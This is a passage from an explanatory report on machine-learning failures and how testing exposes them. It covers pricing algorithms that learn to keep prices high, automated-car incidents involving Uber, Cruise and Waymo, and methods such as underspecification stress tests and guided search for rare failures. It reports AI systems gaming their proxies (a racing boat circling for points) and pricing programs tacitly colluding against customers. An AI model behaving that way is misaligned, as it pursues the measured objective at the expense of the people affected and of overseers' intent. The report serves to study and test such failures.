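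The two studies agree that a simple undercut is usually unprofitable. The newer one makes it hard to argue that the programs had learned to deter undercutting in general, and incomplete learning probably explains much of why prices stayed high. Other studies have found high prices without punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and colleagues in which programs that could not punish still reached high prices. Asker and colleagues found that short-sighted programs priced competitively once they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which Q-learning programs settle on high prices with punishment, and others under which they do so without it.

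Customers pay the same high price in either case.

### Could it happen in a real market?

With mid-range settings, the programs of Calvano and colleagues took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. If sellers changed prices every five minutes, that would be about eight years. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) call such timescales irrelevant to a firm's aims. They also object that both sellers must commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings, at the same moment, even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. In their view, that much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) states that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

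Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train their programs in simulation, which takes seconds. But a program trained with one partner is poorly prepared for another. When the researchers paired programs from different runs, the profit gain fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. The new pairs then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that would still take months if each period lasted five minutes.

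*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced class of algorithms learned collusive pricing much faster in the same simulated market, though only in some runs. This weakens the objection that learning to collude takes too long, but it doesn't explain why rival firms would choose matching programs.

The result also depends on design details. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning programs that explored enough. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) suggests that randomly varying when programs update their prices can reduce collusion.

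The number of available prices matters too, but the evidence on how much is mixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used a price index that runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The index fell from 0.64 with 15 available prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues measured profit instead, and still found a gain of 0.70 with 100 prices. If both sellers charge the same price, an index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit gain of about 0.37, so the difference in measures explains only part of the gap. Training may explain some of the rest, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after 2 million steps whether or not the programs had settled.

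### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a government unit, so researchers have a detailed record of prices. The record doesn't show which stations use pricing software, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from sudden changes in each station's behaviour. They tracked the number of price changes a day, their average size, and how quickly the station responded to a rival, and found the week with the clearest break in each measure. They counted a station as an adopter if the breaks in at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

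Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarise a later version of the study in an article with the same title. That version used four measures, including responses to oil prices and local weather, and classified only about 20% of stations as adopters. The difference shows how much the count depends on the choice of measures.

Adopters might also have had higher margins for other reasons, such as better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. The head office may subsidise the software, and its decision should not depend on conditions at one station. By this method, adoption raised margins over the wholesale price by about 9% in the 2021 version and 15% in the later one.

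The increase depended on local competition. In the 2021 version, adopters with no competitor in their postcode had no significant change in margins. In areas with two stations, margins rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, if both adopted, and did not change if only one adopted. In the published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), margins in areas with two or three stations rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40%, but the MSI (2024) announcement of a talk by Ershov that year gives 30%.

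The software seems to have raised margins by changing how rivals reacted to each other. If it had only predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, but they did not. A station that keeps its price high loses customers when a rival undercuts it, and the rival profits for longer if the station responds slowly. After both stations had adopted the software, each became more likely to match a price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Margins began to rise only about a year later, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

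However, the researchers never saw the programs. Harrington (2024) reports that software from one supplier, a2i Systems, was widely adopted in Germany, so some rivals may have used the same product. If so, the supplier's design could have produced the higher margins without two separate programs learning to coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities find out which software each station uses.

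### What competition law covers

Competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, and using software to carry one out is no defence. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* describes how, in 2016, the UK's competition authority pursued two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon who had agreed not to undercut each other and had programmed their repricing software to follow the agreement.

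Recent American cases concern rivals that share one pricing program. According to Sheppard Mullin's *Collusion By Code* (2026), the US Justice Department argues that competitors who knowingly pool confidential data in such a program can be fixing prices, even if the program only recommends them. In November 2025 the department reached a consent judgment that bars RealPage, whose software landlords use to set rents, from using real-time, granular pricing data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had also reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord.

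In July 2026 a federal appeals court found it plausible that Atlantic City casino hotels had broken antitrust law by sharing a program called Rainmaker. Guests allege that the hotels supplied private data on prices and occupancy and followed the program's recommendations up to 90% of the time (何, 2026, *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*).

The sellers in Calvano's simulation had separate programs and no agreement, and they saw only each other's past prices. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if prices rise as a result. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the UK authority now warns about algorithms that react predictably to market events, because such algorithms make coordination without an agreement more likely. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for authorities to be overly suspicious of pricing algorithms,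 except those that carry out a cartel agreement or that someone wrote in order to collude.

### Testing the programs together

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing algorithms in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in order to keep prices high. The choice of rival in such a test matters a great deal. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their trained programs and measured the price index against different rivals:

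| Rival in the test | Price index |
|---|---|
| The program it trained with | 0.67 |
| A program from another training run | 0.13 |
| Nine scripted rivals, on average | 0.16 |
| A scripted rival that always charges the competitive price | 0.12 |
| A scripted rival that always charges the monopoly price | 0.22 |

An authority that tested one program against scripted rivals would find nearly competitive prices and might approve the program. The seller probably wouldn't be concerned by its own tests either, because it wants profit and the program would be earning more than expected.

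A better test would train the programs together in a realistic model of the market and compare their prices with the competitive price. This requires good estimates of costs and demand. Pairing the programs with new partners would show whether the high prices depend on their having trained together. If the programs will keep learning in use, they must also be free to keep learning after the swap. Frozen programs with new partners look almost harmless, but the ones that Calvano's team allowed to continue learning raised their prices again.

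A firm can't easily run this test, since it would need its rival's program. Calvano and colleagues point out that competition authorities and courts can demand the programs from both firms when they suspect collusion.

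## Automated cars released in stages

Clark and Ershov proposed that authorities test pricing programs before firms use them. California already does something similar with automated cars. These cars are large systems that typically combine learned programs, which classify what the sensors detect, with hand-written rules for much of what the car does next. This section covers them because they have the fullest public record of staged deployment, in which a company releases a system to a few users or places and then to more, with a check before each step.

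### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a lit road where there was no crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and an Uber employee, the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's records and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

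The car had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then predicted its path from its class and earlier positions. It predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane and that an "other" object would stay still. It was not programmed to predict that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk, although it could predict this from the person's movement if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

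| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
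| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. At 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but no alert sounded. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and braked only after the impact.

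The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time.

### Separating the failures

The software never identified the woman as a pedestrian. This was a failure of classification, the part of the software most likely to have been learned. Engineers expect some classification errors, but Uber's design made this one much worse because the software kept discarding her earlier positions. She was walking steadily across the road, so those positions would have shown her heading towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

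Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained its operators to watch for these pedestrians but had not provided for them in the software.

The one-second delay probably mattered less than it seems. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. With instant full braking, it could have stopped in about 21 metres. But Uber limited how hard the car could brake automatically and how quickly the braking force could build up. Under those limits, removing the delay would have reduced the impact speed only to roughly 30 to 35 mph. The software needed to start braking earlier, while it was still predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's lane.

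The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during automated driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With Volvo's system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

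Supervision was weak too. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did, they found 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber's automated-car division had no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

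The NTSB names the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it lists are Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing. Even if a regulator had reviewed Uber's crash record, it might not have been worried, because another vehicle had hit the test car in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that occurred while Uber's cars were driving themselves.

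Uber resumed public testing nine months later on a one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the employee in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and no longer delayed braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact. It also classified the woman correctly, so the simulation doesn't show which change would have been enough.

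### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. It tightened the rules in April 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A company must now start with a trained driver behind the wheel, progress to driverless testing and only then apply for deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe. To carry paying passengers, it must separately satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose requirements the new rules left unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to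 Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The mileage requirement is a weak check by itself. The required distance is far too short to measure rare, serious crashes, and a hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover it in five days. The safety case should therefore matter more, but companies describe how their evidence supports it without submitting all of that evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the full evidence can be long and highly technical.

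The DMV also stopped collecting reports of every time a test driver switched off the automated system, having concluded that they revealed little about safety because they included routine and precautionary interventions. A cautious company could look worse than a careless one. Companies must now report when a driver takes over because the system has malfunctioned. That is closer to what a regulator needs, although a car can drive towards a pedestrian without malfunctioning. The NTSB found that none of the sensors or systems in Uber's car had reported a failure.

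### The Cruise suspension

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise already had permits for driverless testing and deployment in San Francisco when one of its cars seriously mishandled a collision. On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a woman in a crosswalk, and she fell into the Cruise car's path. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over while she was underneath, and moved about 20 feet at up to 7 mph.

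Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering firm, to find out why. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the car had tracked the woman correctly before the impact but then classified the collision as a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* explains that she had dropped out of the lidar's view by then. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the road. Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and told the NHTSA, the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety, that the updated version would have kept the car still.

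Testing with a driver would probably not have revealed this fault. A driver who had just felt the car hit someone would almost certainly have kept it still, so nobody would have found out what the software would do next. Companies can partly solve this problem by simulating what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), for example, counts simulated collisions as well as real ones. A track test with a dummy lying low in front of the car would have been a more direct check.

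The day after the crash, Cruise staff met the DMV and the highway patrol. According to the DMV's order, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and its staff did not mention that the car then moved again. The DMV learned of this movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission then suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco*.

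ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* summarises a milder account from a law firm hired by Cruise. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, the full video in meetings with regulators, but that transmission problems had made it hard or impossible for viewers to see the car pull forward. Staff did not describe the movement aloud. The firm found no proof that they intended to mislead anyone. But Cruise later admitted giving the NHTSA a false report to influence its investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The admission concerns a different agency, but it makes an innocent explanation harder to accept. Staged deployment depends on companies reporting honestly, because they usually hold the recordings.

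Cruise's crash rate was another warning sign. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports that Cruise's driverless cars crashed significantly more often per mile in San Francisco than human ride-hail drivers, while those of its rival Waymo crashed less often. The comparison uses only about a million driverless miles for Waymo and 750,000 for Cruise, and it was published after the suspension. But it includes about 250,000 miles that Cruise had driven under a commercial permit, so California had let the company reach the last stage with a record that looked worse than human drivers'.

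### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is by far the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States. It provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 by early 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It usually opens a new city to a limited number of riders first. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites company figures of 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

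The main peer-reviewed comparisons with human drivers come from Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo. They calculated Waymo's crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to the NHTSA by its driverless miles. They based the human rate on police-reported crashes, adjusted for vehicle type, road type and the many crashes that people never report. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate was 80% lower than the human rate for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). A later study covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

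The corrections involve judgement, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the main result. The estimated human rate would have to be five times too high to cancel an 80% reduction, and about 2.2 times too high to cancel the 55% reduction.

Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers of recent models, which have better safety features. Waymo was involved in this research too, but the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling in a separate analysis of federal data. The number of Waymo accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 because the company put more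 cars on the road.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than human drivers on the roads the studies cover. It can't show how the cars behave in situations that are rare, that seldom end in a crash or that the studies did not include.

### School buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In September 2025 a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one, and the NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses (Michigan Public, 2025). None of these incidents involved a collision, so they would not have affected the company's crash rate.

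Waymo finished updating the software on all its cars by 17 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. But on 12 January 2026, another of its cars passed a bus in Austin while children were boarding.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings. The car correctly stopped, and was the first vehicle to do so. Its software then sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on, so human supervision made the outcome worse.

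Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo's chief safety officer has said that its cars are safer around school buses than people are, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). That may be true, but we can't tell from a count of violations without knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers met a stopped bus. Unlike one driver's bad habit, a software fault can recur in every car running the same version. A successful update can likewise correct the whole fleet within weeks.

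The fault became public because of a television station and a school district whose buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. Many other places have no such cameras. A company expanding into a new city could test for this kind of problem by staging encounters with stopped buses, varying the signals and the direction of approach, and checking for violations as well as crashes.

### Freeways in 2026

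Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025, after the period covered by the 56.7-million-mile study. Freeway driving exposed its cars to high-speed construction zones. In May 2026 the company paused freeway rides after cars drove into such zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeway rides returned in July.

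On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway until it shows it has fixed the problem. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then paused freeway rides in all its other markets, but was continuing freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

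The DMV banned Waymo from one type of road and let it keep operating on ordinary streets. The department's April rules explicitly allow it to restrict where, how fast and in what weather a company can operate. The ban was more precise than the suspension of Cruise, and it sent the company back a stage only where the evidence showed a problem. However, the corrections Waymo made after the incidents in May had not worked well enough. A better check before the July return would have required the cars to handle a range of staged construction zones that the engineers had not used to develop the fix.

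Flooding caused a similar problem in Texas. KEDT's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled cars in May after floodwater washed one off a road in San Antonio. Texas has permitted automated vehicles since 2017 but did not require companies to register and make emergency plans with local police until 2026. The number of automated Teslas registered there grew from 42 in May to more than 1,500 in November. The company mostly decides the pace of release when the law sets few stages.

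### Who bears the risk

Passengers choose to ride in an automated car, but the pedestrians in Tempe and San Francisco had no say in the tests. Neither do children at bus stops or people repairing a freeway. Their elected representatives may have little say either. Before the Cruise crash, San Francisco had asked the Public Utilities Commission to impose safety requirements and expand services in increments, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney applauds DMV decision* (2023). When the DMV suspended Cruise, the city was still asking the commission to reverse its approval of unlimited expansion.

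The strongest reply is that human drivers also put these people at risk. In testimony to the US Senate, the NTSB noted that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018, mostly in crashes linked to human error, and that automation could greatly reduce the number of deaths. If the 80% reduction holds, Waymo's cars would have 20 crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have 100, so a delay that leaves those miles to human drivers would result in 80 more. People rarely blame regulators for these crashes, because nobody can identify the people whom an earlier release would have spared.

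This argument depends on the particular system. In 2023 it would have favoured Waymo's cars, but not Cruise's, over human drivers in San Francisco. It was weaker still for Uber's test cars in 2018, which were not ready to replace drivers and needed a person to intervene in emergencies. Uber could have kept the second employee, watched the camera recordings and made the Volvo's own brakes compatible with its software without stopping its research for long, whereas the crash halted its public testing for nine months.

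The argument is also stronger for the long term than for a short pause. Automated cars still drive a tiny share of American miles, so delaying one fleet by a few months has little direct effect on the number of crashes. Many more people would die if the delay postponed widespread use by the same amount, but a serious accident could also postpone widespread use.

California's freeway ban is harder to judge. Some passengers will presumably switch to human drivers, and if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways as well, the ban will cause some extra injuries. But Waymo had carried passengers on the state's freeways for less than a year, so there is much less evidence about its safety there than on city streets. The known fault also endangers construction workers, who would gain little from passengers having a safer ride.

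## What the cases share and which tests exposed them

Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers on freeways when their trouble with construction zones there became known. OpenAI's researchers watched their boat circle the lagoon with nobody at risk. The table compares how people discovered each failure and how they responded.

| System and behaviour | Proxy or shortcut | What failed | When people noticed | What exposed it | Repair |
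|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat: circles a lagoon | Game score | Objective | After training | Watching it play | Demonstrations or human ratings (suggested) |
| Simulated creatures: fall over or twitch | Average speed in an imperfect simulator | Objective | During the research | Watching them move | Time to fall before measurement; corrected physics |
| CoinRun agent: runs right | Position of the coin | Generalisation | In a planned test | Moving the coin | Random coin positions in some training levels |
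| X-ray networks: recognise the hospital | Hospital of origin | Generalisation | In a research study | Scoring each hospital separately | Equal pneumonia rates at both hospitals in training |
| Pneumonia models: treat asthma as protective | Deaths under usual care | Both | Before use on patients | Reading the rules | Editing one weight or term |
| Care-management score: predicts spending | Cost as a measure of need | Objective | In wide use | Comparing scores with health records | A label combining health and cost |
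| First Epic sepsis model: follows doctors' suspicions | Billing codes and antibiotic orders | Both | In use at hundreds of hospitals | Outside tests; leaving out late scores | New labels, new model, local tuning |
| Pricing programs: keep prices high | Each seller's own profit | Objective, from the customers' side | In simulations | Comparison with the competitive price | Testing programs together (proposed) |
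| Uber's test car: loses track of a pedestrian | Object's class, used to predict its path | Generalisation and hand-written rules | After a death | Crash investigation | Keeping earlier positions; braking without delay |
| Waymo's taxis: pass stopped school buses | Unclear | Unclear | In service | A television station and cameras on buses | Software update, followed by another violation |

The "What failed" column is the least certain. The pneumonia records were accurate, and the models would have gone wrong only if a hospital had used them to change patients' care. The pricing programs did what the sellers wanted, so whether the programs failed depends on whose aims they are judged by.

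People usually found the failure by using information that was not used in training. For the boat, this came from watching the race, and for the care-management score, it came from diagnoses and laboratory results. Another held-out test with the same measure and the same kind of data would probably have missed every failure in the table.

### Hidden failures, combined systems and harm

Some failures are obvious to anyone watching, such as a boat that is on fire and not winning its race. The flaw in the care-management score was harder to see, because a patient's risk score looks the same whether it reflects illness or spending. The score could therefore stay in use until researchers obtained the records to check it. People can also see a failure without treating it as one. Uber's operators, for example, routinely encountered the kind of pedestrian that its software did not expect.

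Some failures appear only when a program works alongside other programs or people. A trained pricing program looked almost competitive against scripted rivals. The sepsis alert seemed accurate partly because doctors had already ordered antibiotics. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus, then drove on after a remote assistant gave it a wrong answer. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) recommends testing a model together with the components it will work with, because their errors can compound in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

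A failure's strangeness is a poor guide to its harm. Agents that surfed on boxes hurt nobody, while the care-management score kept sick patients off a list for extra help by doing something as ordinary as predicting costs. Average accuracy is not a much better guide because, as Rostamzadeh and colleagues point out, it counts a missed stop sign the same whether or not pedestrians are in the picture. They suggest that testers write specific cases, as software engineers do, and rate how serious each failure would be before deciding what to test and fix first.

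### What the simpler tests can find

Watching the system is the easiest test, and it exposed most of the exploits in games and simulators. It works only when an observer can tell good behaviour from bad, so it failed for the robot hand that only seemed to hold an object. It also misses most rare failures, since nobody watches a hundred thousand episodes. For long runs, it helps to record a second measure alongside the reward. The StarCraft agents' win rate fell while their reward rose, which a program could have flagged automatically.

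Changing one feature at a time is the best way to find out what a system relies on. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not heading for it, and swapping the left/right markers on two X-rays showed that the markers affected the diagnosis. But the tester has to think of the feature first and be able to change it without changing anything else. A system that can rely on either of two clues may also pass a test that removes only one.

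Testing on outside data can reveal a drop in performance even when nobody suspected a particular shortcut. But it won't explain the drop, and it misses any shortcut that also works at the new site, as chest drains do. Scoring subgroups separately can catch some of those shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues note that an average over a new data set can hide finer patterns, so tests on altered examples are a useful addition.

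If testers suspect a particular shortcut, they can train a separate model to predict it from the same input, as Zech's team did with the hospital. Success doesn't prove that the original model uses the shortcut. Failure is more reassuring, because a model can't rely on something its input doesn't contain, but it doesn't rule out the shortcut, since the separate model may have been too weak or had too little data.

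Inspecting a model can expose a mistake without new data, as it did with the asthma rule. It works best on small models and on mistakes that look wrong to an expert. It would not have helped with the care-management score, where the problem was the label. Heatmaps extend inspection to image networks, but the ones tested on chest X-rays hardly helped identify wrong predictions.

An audit after release is the only one of these tests that examines the system in actual use. It can reveal changes in the patients or the roads, and what happens when users ignore the output or rely on it too much. But by then people have already been harmed. Auditors also need data that the owner may not share, and the system may have influenced the outcomes they want to check. For example, if a hospital treats every patient the system flags, it can't easily find out how many of them needed treatment. Rostamzadeh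 and colleagues recommend that developers publish which tests they ran and which the model failed, which would at least show auditors where to start.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere, as in their epidemic example. They devised a way to detect this in models too complicated to analyse by hand. The tester trains the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, usually the random seed. After confirming that the copies have similar held-out scores, the tester gives them all a stress test. If the stress-test scores vary much more than the held-out scores, the training data did not determine how the model would behave under those conditions.

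Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then stress-tested the copies on severely altered versions of the test photographs.

| Test photographs | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
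| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on unaltered ones. A copy's score on unaltered photographs had no clear relation to its score on altered ones, so a designer who picked the copy with the best ordinary score would not reliably have got one that did well on altered photographs. A larger classifier, first trained on a much bigger collection, was more accurate on every test but had the same problem. The scores of its 30 copies had a standard deviation of 0.1 points on unaltered photographs and 1.9 points on those with changed contrast.

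The researchers found similar differences in a model that detects diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUROCs varied more on these pictures than on the standard test. The new camera supplied only 287 pictures, against 3,712 in the standard test, but the difference was larger than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar cameras, but the reliability of their estimates clearly differed for the fifth. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker. Its accuracy varied between copies for some skin types, but for most of them chance could account for the variation.

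Another of their experiments resembles the sepsis case. The model predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Most patients have the relevant blood test in the morning, while those who need closer monitoring may have extra tests at other hours. A model can therefore predict kidney injury partly from when staff order tests, which differs between hospitals. The researchers trained 15 copies of the model, then shifted the times in the test records and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The copies' scores fell and varied more. The changes reversed many decisions in each of two copies that differed only in their random seed, but the reversed decisions were mostly for different patients or at different times in one copy than in the other.

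How much the copies differ can help designers choose a repair. Sometimes the most accurate model possible has to use the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, so they improved predictions on the training data. Every accurate copy would learn to use them, so the designers would need different data.

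In an underspecified case, some equally accurate models don't use the shortcut, so designers can add a requirement that favours those models without losing accuracy. The kidney model did as well on the held-out test when trained without the time of day, although the researchers call this result preliminary. They also trained 100 copies of a language model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Some copies relied much more than others on stereotypes about which jobs women do, and this reliance was only weakly related to their accuracy.

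If all the copies fail in the same way, the cause is less clear. The shortcut may be necessary for high accuracy, or the learning method may favour it, as in CoinRun.

This method also can't reveal a weakness that no stress test covers. In a further experiment with 100 language models, scores on one stress test were usually a poor predictor of scores on another unless both tests targeted the same weakness. Changing only the seed probably understates the problem, since designers make many other arbitrary choices. The tester must also pay to train every copy.

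### Searching for rare failures

A tester who knows what a failure looks like may still struggle to find one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand but still fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester using random starting positions would have needed more than 300,000 episodes, longer than the humanoid's whole training, to have a 95% chance of seeing a fall.

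They sped up the search by using failures from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. For each training episode, they recorded the starting position, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent fell. They trained a second network on these records to predict the chance of a fall from any starting position. To test the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with new batches until it fell.

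They did the same with a simulated racing car, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and a failure was hitting a wall. The table gives the median results for five agents in each task.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to first failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to first failure, guided search | 5 | 33 |
| Time, random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
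| Time, guided search including training the predictor | 6 minutes | 76 minutes |

A simpler method, rerunning the starting positions from which an agent had failed in training, usually beat random testing on the humanoid. But it found no failures for one of the five agents, because that agent had learned to cope with those positions while still falling from others.

Guided search finds failures much more often than they normally occur, so the tester has to correct for this when estimating the true failure rate. Suppose 1% of starting positions are difficult and the agent falls from one in 100 of these, but never from the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a thousand random episodes would probably include no falls. If the tester instead starts half of the thousand episodes from difficult positions, the agent should fall about five times. Difficult positions are 50 times as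 common in this test as they normally are, so each fall counts as one fiftieth of a fall. The estimated failure rate is 5 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Uesato and colleagues used a version of this correction with their predicted risks. They needed 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000 to estimate the humanoid's true failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. They also compared 50 copies of the humanoid saved at different stages of training. In a long random test, 36 of the copies never fell, which left no basis for choosing between them. The guided method picked one that was more than three times as reliable as a random choice from those 36.

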